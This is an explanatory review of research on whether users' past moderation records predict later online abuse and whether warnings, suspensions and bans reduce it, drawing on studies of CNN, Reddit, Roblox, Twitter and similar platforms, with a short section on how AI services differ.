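# Does past abuse predict future abuse online, and do account bans work on people who misuse AI services?

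## What exactly is being asked?

Toxic conduct (insults, harassment, threats and similar behaviour that breaks a community's rules) has been a problem on forums, social networks and online games since the early days of the internet. The companies and volunteers who run these communities penalise accounts that break the rules with warnings, suspensions (temporary loss of access) or bans (permanent loss of access), hoping to stop the behaviour. Many also keep records of past violations and use them to judge who is likely to break the rules again. Providers, the companies that run AI models and give people access to them, now use similar tools. Some of their users misuse a model, for example to commit fraud or attack computer systems. Others probe it, repeatedly testing what they can make it do against its rules.

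This practice depends on the answers to two questions. The first is whether moderators can use users' records to predict who will offend next. The second is whether a sanction causes a user to behave differently afterwards. The two are easy to confuse because a high rate of reoffence among people with long records looks like proof both that records predict reoffence and that sanctions fail.

The two questions can have different answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a forum catches 2,000 users breaking a rule in January, half of whom have earlier violations on record. A moderator tosses a coin for each user and gives a week's suspension to those who get heads. In the three months after that week, 40% of the users with a record offend again, compared with 10% of those without one, and these rates are the same whether or not the user was suspended. On this forum, a user's record is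 a good predictor of reoffending, but suspension has no effect. Suppose a second forum runs the same experiment and finds that 20% of the users who weren't suspended offend again, compared with 10% of those who were, whether or not they have a record. Suspension halves repeat offending there, but a user's record doesn't help predict it.

*Prediction Policy Problems*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, draws the same distinction with the weather. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, but someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought needs to know whether dancing brings rain. A moderator considering a ban needs both kinds of knowledge, because a ban prevents nothing if the person would never have offended again or if they carry on exactly as before under another account.

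*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) puts the difference into notation that fits moderation well. Let X stand for what the moderators know about a user, and let Y be 1 if the user offends again and 0 if not. Y(0) is the outcome if the moderators leave the user alone, and Y(1) is the outcome for the same user after a sanction. The risk is E[Y(0) | X], the share of users with record X who would offend again if left alone. The effect of the sanction is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], and a negative number means that the sanction reduces offending. The causal question is the harder one because a moderator on a given day either suspends a user or does not, so nobody ever observes both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same person.

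The users most likely to reoffend are not necessarily the ones who respond best to a sanction. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) used data from July and August 2024 on the game platform Roblox. It found that users with more past violations reoffended more often, and that longer suspensions reduced their reoffending by a smaller proportion. Past data are also hard to interpret because moderators had already warned or suspended many of the users in them. If a user goes a year without violations after a suspension, the suspension may have worked, or the user may never have been much of a risk.

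### The ladder of sanctions

Moderators usually start by removing the offending content, the mildest step. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) describes this as the most common step, often with no further consequence for the author. The next steps are warnings, which many platforms count as strikes, then suspensions of increasing length, and finally a ban. Some platforms also take away a single feature, such as live streaming, as an intermediate step. One grave violation can lead straight to a ban. Removal deals with one post, while the other steps are account-level sanctions, which apply to the account and affect its owner's future use of the platform.

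ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, has a short ladder of this kind. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) reports that each removed comment counts as a formal public warning, that the commenter can appeal, and that a third removal within six months brings a temporary loss of access. Terms vary by platform. Wikipedia calls a suspension a temporary block and uses "ban" for a formal withdrawal of editing rights, which may also have an end date.

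A sanction can reduce later abuse in three ways. The first is deterrence, where the user could offend again but doesn't because they fear the penalty. Onlookers may also be deterred, which criminologists call general deterrence. The second is incapacitation, where the user loses the access they need to post abuse. The third is teaching the rule, which is important because many social media users do not know that rules exist. Drawing on earlier research, Blackwell (2025) reports in *Content Moderation Futures* that these users often first learn of a rule after breaking it, frequently by accident.

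All three appear among the purposes in Wikipedia's blocking policy. Administrators may block an editor to prevent continuing damage, deter further disruption, or encourage a more congenial style of editing within the community's norms. They should normally explain the rules and warn people first, but they may immediately block an account that exists only for vandalism. The policy also covers sanctions that backfire. Administrators should not block someone merely to cool them down, because such blocks often have the opposite effect.

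These mechanisms are hard to tell apart in practice. A warning states the rule and threatens the user in the same message. Timing helps somewhat, because incapacitation ends when access returns, while fear and knowledge can last longer. But a user with a spare account may never lose access. For that reason, Gleason and colleagues counted reoffences from the start of a suspension rather than from its end, so their totals include some hours or days when the longer suspension was simply keeping people out.

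### What a forecast is worth

Studies of prediction often report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen user who will go on to offend than to a randomly chosen user who will not. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

The AUC takes no account of how rare offenders are, and for a moderator that matters a great deal. The share of all users who will go on to offend is the base rate. The share of flagged users who really do go on to offend is the positive predictive value, and it can be low even for a very good model. Suppose a model flags 80% of future offenders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. (If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96.) Here is what happens among 100,000 users at two different base rates:

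| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Future offenders | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Future offenders with a flag | 800 | 16,000 |
| Other users with a flag | 4,950 | 4,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 80% |

The model is the same in both columns. When only one user in a hundred will offend, the 5% false alarm rate applies to so many non-offenders that false alarms far outnumber correct flags. A positive predictive value of 14% may be enough for a friendly reminder of the rules, but it would be a poor basis for a ban, since about six in seven of the flagged users would not have offended. The base rate is much higher among people whom moderators have just sanctioned than among all account holders, so we can infer little about one group from a result for the other.

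Hospitals have had a similar problem. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. In external tests, it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis.

A record also contains only the violations that somebody noticed. If moderators watch flagged users more closely, they will catch more of what those users do, which will partly explain why the forecast looks accurate. Even an accurate forecast doesn't show that acting on it helps. In medicine, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* sets out formally how a model can predict well and still harm patients once doctors base treatment on it.

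### Why people improve after their worst day

Moderators usually act when somebody has just behaved unusually badly, which makes the effect of a sanction hard to measure. For example, a user might post two abusive comments in a typical month, but sometimes none and sometimes six. Suppose moderators send a warning after a month with six. The user will probably post about two the next month, and would have done so without the warning. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that two-thirds drop to the warning.

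Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Implementation Science Workshop*, a commentary on patients who use health care very heavily, explains that a measured value reflects a true value plus chance. When a measured value is extreme, chance has probably moved it in that direction and is unlikely to move it as far the next time. After a very high blood pressure reading, the next one is usually lower, even without treatment.

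Criminologists have argued for decades about whether a drop in offending after a sanction shows that the sanction worked. In several American studies from the 1970s, delinquency among young offenders fell by 60 to 70% after an intervention, whatever the intervention was. Maltz, Gordon and colleagues (1980), in *Artifact in Pretest-Posttest Designs*, attributed a substantial part of the fall to judges picking youths whose recent records were at their worst. The size of that part is disputed, and a later reply, *A Selection Artifact in Delinquency Data Revisited*, identified an error in a related analysis by Maltz and another colleague. A drop after a sanction is therefore weak evidence by itself that the sanction worked, though the sanction may still have had an effect.

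Fading anger adds to the effect. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a ChangeMyView user may be at "maximum anger" when posting the comment that moderators remove, and may calm down afterwards whether or not anyone removes it. Some users also leave, so researchers who follow only those who come back after a sanction may be studying an unusually committed or unusually well-behaved group.

To account for this, researchers need a comparison group whose recent behaviour was just as bad, and the best way to get one is to assign sanctions at random. Any improvement that would have happened anyway is then spread evenly over both groups and cancels out when researchers compare them. Gleason and colleagues ran two such trials on Roblox between July 19 and August 14, 2024. They randomly gave 511,304 users with a first violation in the past month a suspension of either an hour or a day, and 262,745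 users with a second violation either one day or three. Because every user in both trials was suspended, the results show what a longer suspension adds but not what would have happened without one.

A control group can also reveal that an intervention that looked successful had no clear effect. In *Taming toxic talk*, a field experiment with 893 participants between August 2023 and April 2024, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users whose toxic comments moderators had removed to discuss this with a chatbot. Many reflected on their behaviour and some expressed remorse, so the conversations alone would probably have made the project look like a success. But in the following month, these users' conduct did not differ significantly from that of the control group.

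Srinivasan and colleagues decided against an experiment, on practical and ethical grounds, because it would have meant interfering with a community that worked well. They used the moderators' delays instead. In about 40% of cases, more than two hours passed between a bad comment and its removal, and some users went on commenting in the meantime. The researchers compared each such user's last comment before the removal with the first one after it. They then compared that change with the change over the same period in a matched user who had also broken the rules but was still waiting for a removal. They applied this method to ChangeMyView data from January 2013 to March 2018. By this estimate, removal immediately reduced rule-breaking but did not reduce swearing, although swearing had fallen in a simple before-and-after analysis. The method assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated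 to how the user behaves, which may not hold if moderators deal with the worst comments first.

### How an AI service differs from a forum

Forum users read each other's posts and report abuse, and every sanction in the Roblox experiments began with a report from another user. Conversations with an AI model are private, so there is usually no other user to report them. TSPA notes that private messaging services tend to rely on reports because scanning messages intrudes on privacy, but that few reports come in when everyone involved benefits, as in a private group for buying and selling drugs. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a fraud has similarly little reason to report it, so the provider has to find most misuse itself, and a user's record depends on what its detection catches. An AI model can also refuse a request. Forum moderators often arrive after an abusive post has done its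 damage, whereas a refused request may leave only a failed attempt, and it is often unclear whether the user meant harm, was curious or didn't know the rule. Bans also have a different effect, because a banned AI user loses a tool rather than an audience, and no other users see the ban and take it as a warning.

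## How well does a user's record predict later abuse?

The most detailed early evidence comes from the comment sections of three American websites, CNN (news), Breitbart (political news) and IGN (gaming). In *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2015) used a complete log of the comments from March 2012 to August 2013, which covered 1.7 million users and nearly 40 million posts. Disqus, the company that hosted the discussions, supplied the log and a list of the users whom moderators had banned. The researchers wanted to know whether a user's first few posts could predict a ban.

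### Predicting bans from ten posts

The researchers kept only banned users who had written at least five posts and had joined after the log began, so that they could follow each one from the start. They dropped users with more than one ban and, to remove spammers, users who had posted links. That left 10,476 banned users on CNN, 660 on IGN and 736 on Breitbart.

Future-banned users were unusually active. On CNN, they typically wrote 264 posts, compared with 22 for the average user, so a model could have scored well just by identifying frequent posters. To prevent this, the researchers paired each future-banned user with someone who was never banned but had written about as many posts at about the same daily rate.

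The model used 35 measurements of each user's first ten posts. Twenty described the text, such as how readable it was and how much swearing it contained. Six described activity, such as posts per day and posts per thread. Four captured how other users reacted, including votes, replies and reports. The last five measured the share of posts that moderators had deleted and how that share changed over the ten posts. Only these five are a record of violations in the ordinary sense. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on nine-tenths of the users and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until every user had been in a test. The table gives the AUC averaged over the three sites.

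| What the model used | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Word pairs in the posts | 0.69 |
| Share of posts deleted, nothing else | 0.73 |
| Everything except the moderators' actions | 0.79 |
| Everything, first five posts only | 0.80 |
| Everything, first ten posts | 0.82 |
| Everything, trained on one site and tested on another | 0.74 |

Deletions alone predict bans fairly well, but the model did better with no information from moderators. On CNN, other users' reactions alone predicted bans as well as moderators' actions alone (both had an AUC of 0.75), and the text was the weakest predictor (0.62). Wording was also less useful across sites. A model based on word pairs fell to 0.58, close to guessing, on a site it had not seen, while the full model kept most of its accuracy.

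The model was much better at identifying some future-banned users than others, which its average performance doesn't show. About half of these users had more than half of their posts deleted. The model's recall, meaning the share of future-banned users it flagged, was 99% for this group but only 41% for the rest. Users with fewer deletions looked much like everyone else until the second half of their time on the site, when their deletion rate began to climb. Giving them more weight in training raised their recall to 57% and lowered the other group's by two percentage points. The model therefore worked best on people whom moderators were already dealing with every day, and for whom they had little need of a forecast.

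Predictions also became steadily less accurate when the researchers used five consecutive posts from further back before the ban. The first ten posts were less informative about users who went on to write a great deal. Something changes shortly before a ban, either in the user or in how the community treats them. A substantial number of users who began with at least half their posts deleted also improved, with fewer deletions as time went on. An early record therefore becomes less useful as time passes.

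Still, early warning could have helped these communities. On CNN, users who were eventually banned lasted an average of 42 days, and moderators deleted an average of 124 posts from each user before banning them.

### The same model on a whole site

Half the users in the test data were later banned. The model's positive predictive value on this data was 0.80, so four in five of the users it flagged were later banned. Bans were much rarer on the sites themselves, where moderators banned 3.3% of all users on CNN, 2.2% on Breitbart and 1.7% on IGN over the 18 months.

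The following formula converts a model's accuracy into a positive predictive value at any base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Sensitivity is the same as recall, and specificity is the share of non-offenders whom the model correctly does not flag. Cheng and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 0.74, so this example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.74 and that the base rate is 3.3%, the figure for CNN.

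1. Correct flags, as a share of all users: 0.74 × 0.033 = 0.0244.
2. False alarms: (1 − 0.74) × (1 − 0.033) = 0.26 × 0.967 = 0.2514.
3. All flags: 0.0244 + 0.2514 = 0.2758.
4. Positive predictive value: 0.0244 / 0.2758 = 0.089, or about 9%.

Among 100,000 users, the model would flag 27,584, of whom 2,442 would later be banned. Flagged users are more than seven times as likely to be banned as unflagged ones (8.9% against 1.2%). But banning everyone with a flag would remove 25,142 people who would not otherwise have been banned, about ten for every one who would.

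The 9% depends on the assumed accuracy, and using the reported 0.80 instead raises it to 12%. In a half-and-half test, 0.80 means a flag is four times as common among future-banned users as among the rest. CNN has 33 future-banned users for every 967 others, so the ratio among flagged users is 132 (33 × 4) to 967, which means about 12% of them are later banned. The true figure could be higher still, because the 3.3% includes people who commented once or twice and left, and bans are probably more common among those who reach ten posts. The model was also better at telling future-banned users from users in general (an AUC of 0.87) than from equally active ones.

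A moderator can also require stronger evidence before flagging anyone. At a base rate of 3.3%, for half the flags to be correct, future offenders must be about 29 times as likely to be flagged as everyone else. A model that caught 30% of future offenders, and so missed 70%, could wrongly flag only 1% of the others.

Rarity causes the same difficulty for systems that judge single posts. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from September 21, 2022. Only 0.29% were hateful. The best available classifiers placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of their scores. That ranking is strong, but it implies that only about one in 22 of the top-scoring tweets was hateful. No threshold gave both few misses and few false alarms, and the researchers concluded that classifiers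 should be used to select posts for human reviewers, who would then make the decisions.

### What a record measures

Moderation professionals tend to treat a long record as evidence of character. Those Blackwell interviewed wanted penalties to reflect an offender's history, and argued that people who keep breaking rules after a chance to adjust are doing so deliberately. That is plausible if moderators are equally likely to notice any user's violations, but a record depends on what moderators notice as well as on what the user does.

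Cheng and colleagues tried to test whether users' records reflected real conduct. They asked crowd workers, who saw only the text of a post, to rate how appropriate it was on a scale from 1 to 5. On CNN, the average rating for users who were later banned fell from 3.0 for their early posts to 2.3 for their last ones. For users who were never banned, it fell from 3.5 to 3.2. This is good evidence that the records reflected real conduct, because raters who didn't know users' histories still scored the future-banned users lower from the start, and the gap widened over time.

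Moderators also became less tolerant of users who were later banned. The researchers paired posts of similar predicted quality, one from the first tenth of a user's time on the site and one from the last tenth. Moderators were more likely to delete the later post if the user was one who would be banned, but the timing made no significant difference for other users. A rising deletion rate therefore reflected both worse behaviour and less tolerance, so a model that treats it as a measure of behaviour alone will overstate how much the user has changed.

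Enforcement may even cause some of the conduct it punishes. Cheng and colleagues compared two groups of users whose first five posts were of similar quality. Moderators had deleted at least four of each user's first five posts in one group and at most one in the other. The users with more deletions wrote worse posts over the next five. The researchers took this as evidence that unfair deletion makes people behave worse, and they may well be right. But their measure of quality was crude. It came from a text model with an AUC of 0.70, trained on ratings from people who agreed with each other only moderately. A moderator who could see the whole thread may have spotted baiting or deliberate derailment that the score missed, and a user who baits people in their first five posts will probably do it in the next five too.

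Using enforcement as the outcome creates a more general problem. On all three sites, moderators decided both which posts to delete and which users to ban, so a model that predicts bans from deletions is partly predicting that moderators will continue to dislike the same users. Leaving out the deletions, as the version with an AUC of 0.79 did, only partly solves this, because moderators still decide who counts as an offender.

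Suppose 2,000 users behave identically, each breaking one rule this year and one next year. Moderators happen to watch half of them more closely, perhaps because those users post in busier threads, and catch 30% of their violations, compared with 10% for the other half. At the end of the first year, 400 users have a record. In the second year, moderators catch 100 of those 400 again, or 25%, but only 300 of the 1,600 users with a clean record, or 19%. A record therefore seems to predict violations, even though everyone behaves the same. If moderators respond by watching everyone with a record and catch 60% of their violations, the gap grows to 60% against 19%, which makes the prediction appear correct.

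To detect this, a platform would need a measure of conduct that doesn't depend on where moderators look, such as a random sample of all posts, rated by people who can't see the users' records. Tonneau and colleagues' audit of Twitter comes close to that. Five months after posting, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had suspended only 8.4% of the users who wrote them. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets. After adjustment for other differences, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to come down than neutral tweets, while the difference for hateful tweets was small. A model trained on Twitter's removals in 2022 would therefore have been better at detecting scammers than people who post hate, and a clean record on Twitter was very weak evidence that a user hadn't posted any hate.

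*A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) reports a similar result for a newer social network. By November 2024, Bluesky had acted against about 0.5% of the accounts in the data, and these accounts were no more toxic than the others. Bluesky may have had good reasons to act against them, such as spam, but the sanctions were not a record of toxic conduct.

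### Whose posts the classifiers flag

On large platforms, software finds many of the violations in a user's record, so the record includes the software's errors. These errors affect some groups more than others. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech or abuse, then ran them on tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. With all five collections, the classifiers tended to label the African American English tweets as abusive at substantially higher rates.

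Much of the bias comes from the people who label the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews this research, including a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues. That study found that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. In later work, Sap's group found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on such labels learns to flag harmless tweets in African American English and to miss anti-Black abuse.

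Automated detectors also misjudge slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. Sabadin and colleagues describe a test of four hate speech detectors, two of them commercial, on harmless sentences containing such slurs. The detectors classified only about 18% to 40% of these sentences correctly, though they were almost perfect on harmless swearing. In another study in the review, a widely used toxicity scorer rated a significant number of prominent American drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, apparently because it treated affectionate mock insults as real ones.

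Better training can reduce the problem. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to recognise toxic sentences while relying less on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false alarms on African American English, with little loss of overall accuracy.

Newer models interpret context much better than those of 2019, but the bias has not gone away. Davidson's *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (2025) compares AI models' verdicts on simulated social media posts with those of 1,854 people. The posts varied in their use of slurs and in who appeared to have written them. The larger models weighed context much as people did, but biases linked to demographics and to particular words persisted. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews further evidence that dialect alone still leads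 automated systems to flag harmless posts disproportionately. It also cites Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models such as GPT-4 described African Americans in positive terms when a text named the group, but made negative judgements when dialect was the only clue to it. A developer who tests for bias by naming groups could therefore miss bias triggered by dialect.

The accuracy of moderation systems varies by language as well as dialect. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems, from a keyword list to two recent AI moderation models, on telling hateful sentences from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the systems did reliably worse than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better than the simpler ones in nine languages, but their results were close to guessing in Arabic and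 in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. Speakers of those languages may therefore get strikes they don't deserve, while people who abuse them may keep a clean record.

A user's record can also depend on which moderation software the platform uses. The Annenberg School for Communication describes an experiment in which Fasching and Lelkes gave several moderation systems the same 1.3 million computer-generated sentences. The 2024 AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation tool from the company Mistral treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group the slur refers to. Other systems gave more weight to the sentence's overall sentiment. The same sentence could therefore add a violation to a user's record on one platform but not on another.

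A small bias in how a classifier judges posts can become a large bias in users' records. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of one group's harmless posts and 2% of another's, and a platform suspends people after three strikes. If everybody writes 100 harmless posts and the errors are independent, 8% of the first group will reach three strikes, compared with 32% of the second, a fourfold difference from a doubled error rate. A model that uses past strikes to predict future ones will also appear to be right about these innocent users, because the classifier will keep wrongly flagging the way they write.

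### Newer forecasts

*Before the Outrage* (Ollagnier, 2025) reviewed over 49 studies that try to forecast antisocial behaviour online. Some predict whether a conversation will turn nasty or how far a hateful post will spread, and others estimate the risk that a particular user will offend, including after a ban. The review found that data are scarce, that researchers have few common benchmarks, and that models have to account for behaviour that changes over time.

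*Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) examined nearly 500 million comments posted on Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before 2013, users on both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. The Disqus log behind the CNN, IGN and Breitbart results covers the months on either side of that reversal. A model trained on how users changed in one period would have predicted the wrong direction of change in the other, so the accuracy figures from 2012 and 2013 may not hold for today's platforms.

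Few studies isolate earlier violations as a predictor of later abuse, but the Roblox study does. Its reoffence rates are in the section on warnings and suspensions, which also covers predicting reoffence after a Wikipedia block.

On Reddit, how well one removal predicts another depends on the type of violation. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) followed 9.3 million users who had received a message explaining a removal between January 2021 and December 2025. Most were not moderated again, but about half of the 11.8 million messages concerned matters such as a new account or too little "karma", the points users earn from other users' votes. Only about 1% concerned harmful or illegal content. The researchers gave each user a compliance score between 0 and 1, which was high for people who kept posting without an unusual number of further removals. It averaged 0.88 after formatting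 mistakes and 0.77 after harmful or illegal content. Counting every removal equally would therefore treat forgetting to tag a post the same as threatening someone. The study also counts only removals that came with an explanation to a named user, so some users recorded as having no second removal probably had one.

What users wrote in the past may predict later abuse better than a count of their violations. In *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit's "Great Ban" of June 29, 2020, when the company closed many communities, including the pro-Trump forum r/The_Donald. They took 16,828 users who had been active in the closed communities and computed 753 measurements from their earlier comments, including measures of activity, writing style, emotions and estimated personality traits. They used these to estimate how many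 of the users would become more or less toxic elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months after the ban.

Earlier toxicity was by far the most useful predictor. The toxicity measurements alone gave an error about 12% lower than all 753 measurements together, because most of the others only added noise. The best model used 10 of the 69 subgroups of measurements. Removing toxicity scores from it raised the error by 11%, almost as much as the sum of the increases from removing each of the other nine separately. A third of the 69 subgroups did not help predict toxicity, activity or the range of communities people took part in.

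The model estimates shares of a group, so it doesn't identify which individuals will get worse. It also predicts the change from each user's earlier toxicity level, so part of the connection between earlier toxicity and that change is built in. Because of regression to the mean, high earlier toxicity would predict a drop even if the ban had done nothing.

People with a toxic history may also react differently to an intervention. In the Reddit chatbot experiment, Foote and colleagues found that users who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. The friendly, reflective conversations were mostly with people who seldom posted abuse, so the chatbot had less bad behaviour to change.

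Most of this work examines one intervention at a time, which makes it hard to tell a general pattern from a peculiarity of one event. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) provides data on 25 interventions between 2015 and 2023 and more than 339,000 users, covering the three months before and after each intervention. Researchers can use the dataset to check whether a model trained on one ban also works for others. It includes only people who had posted at least ten messages in the affected community, so it is less useful for predicting what newcomers will do.

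One forecast has been tried on a live platform. Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025), in *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users*, worked with Pigg Party, a Japanese avatar chat app popular with teenagers. Their model predicted, with an AUC of 0.87, who would commit a violation related to sexual grooming the next day, such as asking for photos or personal details. It used two weeks of data on whom people contacted and how often, and a few facts about the account, but didn't include the content of messages. Like other models trained on enforcement data, it has the weakness that its labels came from moderators. The researchers assumed that predators the moderators had missed behave like those they had caught.

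The trial ran from February to June 2022. Every day the system listed the 100 players at highest risk of committing a violation and the 100 at highest risk of being a target, leaving out anyone the moderators had already penalised. A randomly chosen half of the app's users received a message if they were listed, and the other half did not. The researchers knew that many of those listed had done nothing wrong and that some were likely victims, so they kept the list short and the message mild. The message restated the rules and explained that the player's habits resembled those of people who had run into trouble before.

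Half of the listed players were sent no message, so the trial shows how a high-risk group behaves without a warning. Their violations peaked around the day the system listed them and then fell rapidly, so the forecast was mainly useful for the near future. The trial also shows that a high risk score doesn't identify who a warning will help. The system rated players with male avatars as higher risk, but the message had no clear effect on them. Among players with female avatars, the message reduced violations by 22% in the first two weeks, and a smaller reduction lasted for about 12 weeks.

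## Is abuse the work of a few repeat offenders or of many ordinary users?

Even a perfect forecast of who will offend most is of limited use if most abuse comes from people who rarely offend. Suppose a forum has 100,000 users. A thousand of them each write five abusive posts a month, and the other 99,000 each write one a year. Members of the first group offend 60 times as often, so they soon have long records. But together they write 5,000 abusive posts a month, while everyone else writes 8,250. Banning the whole first group would therefore remove at most 38% of the abuse. Banning every ordinary user who offends in a given month would take about 8,250 bans and prevent fewer than 700 abusive posts a month after that.

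How the numbers fall on real platforms depends on what researchers count: offenders or offences, and how bad a post has to be.

### Toxic accounts on Reddit

For *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022), Kumar, Hancock and colleagues collected 2.2 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021. They kept English comments of 15 to 300 characters, left out adult forums, and scored the rest with Perspective, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. They counted an account as abusive if at least one of its comments scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity. This definition covered 929,000 accounts, or 3.1% of all accounts that commented. These accounts posted 14 million comments that scored above 0.8, which the researchers classed as toxic.

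The abusive accounts also wrote a third of all comments, and fewer than 3% of their comments were toxic. Their share is so large partly because someone who writes thousands of comments has more chances to write at least one toxic comment. The researchers concluded that mass bans would probably be untenable, because Reddit would lose so much ordinary conversation.

They sorted the accounts into three classes by what share of each account's comments was toxic, how many of its forums it was toxic in, and how often it exceeded the usual level of toxicity there. The last two columns give medians.

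| Class | Share of accounts | Share of toxic comments | Comments per account | Share of them toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 71% | 71% | 521 | 2.4% |
| Moderate | 24% | 26% | 144 | 7.2% |
| Serial | 4.3% | 3.1% | 25 | 18% |

The repeated 71% in the first row is probably correct, although it looks like a copying error. It also appears in the paper's introduction and table (a passage in the text has 70%), and with it the three shares of toxic comments add up to 100%. These shares cover only comments by classified accounts. The researchers could classify only 489,000 accounts, or 53%, because the others hadn't been active enough in forums with a stable level of toxicity.

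The class names are misleading. A typical "occasional" account posted about 12 toxic comments in 18 months (2.4% of 521), while a typical "serial" one posted four or five (18% of 25). These figures are rough because they come from multiplying medians, but it is clear which type posted more. "Serial" here means that a large share of a short comment history was toxic. Some of those histories may be short because moderators banned the account or because it was a throwaway.

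The classes therefore don't show how concentrated the abuse was. The paper also reports that about 16,000 accounts each posted at least 100 toxic comments. Together they must have written at least 1.6 million, or 11% of the total, although they were fewer than 2% of the abusive accounts. Most of them can't have been in the serial class, because that class wrote too few toxic comments. They were mainly very busy users, most of whose comments were harmless. Nearly two-thirds of the abusive accounts had only one comment above 0.9, and 9% had five or more.

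A small group of accounts posted much of the abuse on Reddit, but the many occasional offenders together posted more. The heavy offenders' true share may be larger than it looks, since one person can run several accounts and Kumar and colleagues could count only accounts. Moderators were also removing persistent offenders throughout, which kept their share down.

### The same score, with and without a record

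To check the method, the researchers took random samples of 200 comments above a given Perspective score, with separate samples for abusive accounts and other accounts, and two raters judged whether each comment was toxic. Among comments scoring above 0.8, 72% of those from abusive accounts were toxic, compared with 29% of those from other accounts. With samples of that size, chance could move either figure by about six percentage points, far too little to explain the gap.

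A flagged comment from an account with a record of posting very toxic comments was about 2.6 times as likely to be toxic as harmless, while one from an account without such a record was about 2.4 times as likely to be harmless as toxic. This is because toxic comments are much rarer among people who have never posted a very toxic one.

The comparison isn't quite even because accounts without a record had, by definition, no comments above 0.9. All their flagged comments therefore scored between 0.8 and 0.9, while about an eighth of the abusive accounts' flagged comments scored higher. Leaving those out would lower the 72% by only about a point. The raters could also have widened the gap if they knew which group a comment came from.

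The figure shows how much an account's record helps in interpreting an ambiguous comment. It isn't a forecast, because the record could include comments posted after the one in question. Whether the researchers required two, three, four or five very toxic comments before calling an account abusive, around 70% of its flagged comments were truly toxic.

In the same study, 88% of the abusive accounts that posted every week showed no upward or downward trend in toxicity. That fits the idea that abuse is a stable habit, although a trend is hard to detect in someone who posts a toxic comment every month or two.

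Events still affected the share of comments that were toxic. It rose from 0.7% in a three-day period at the start of May 2020 to 0.9% in the last three days of the month, after the murder of George Floyd. The number of abusive accounts taking part hardly changed. Most of the rise came from the same accounts posting more toxic comments, often in forums about the protests.

### Bad moods and bad threads

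The three researchers who had studied bans on CNN, Breitbart and IGN later worked with Michael Bernstein to study how circumstances affect trolling. Their paper, *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017), begins with an experiment on 667 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant had five minutes to answer 15 quiz questions. Half got easy questions and averaged 11.2 correct answers. The other half got hard ones, averaged 1.9, and were told they had scored below the supposed average of eight. In a questionnaire, this second group reported being angrier, more tired and more depressed than the first.

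Everyone then read a short article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders, and had to post at least one comment. The first three comments under the article were hostile for half of each group and civil for the other half. Two raters who didn't know which group a participant was in judged the 791 posts that participants wrote. They counted a post as trolling if it was offensive, irrelevant or likely to provoke anger.

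| | Civil first comments | Hostile first comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

The paper's text swaps the two middle figures, but its statistical analysis supports the version above, because a bad mood raised the odds of trolling by 89% and hostile comments raised them by 68%.

The researchers decided which quiz and comments each participant got, so this is good evidence that circumstances cause bad behaviour in people who didn't come looking for a fight. It is weaker evidence about serious abuse, because the raters' definition of trolling included sarcasm and off-topic remarks, and more than a third of posts counted as trolling even under the best conditions. The participants were also paid to comment under random usernames. The researchers had no information about participants' past behaviour, so the experiment can't show whether some were more prone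 to trolling than others.

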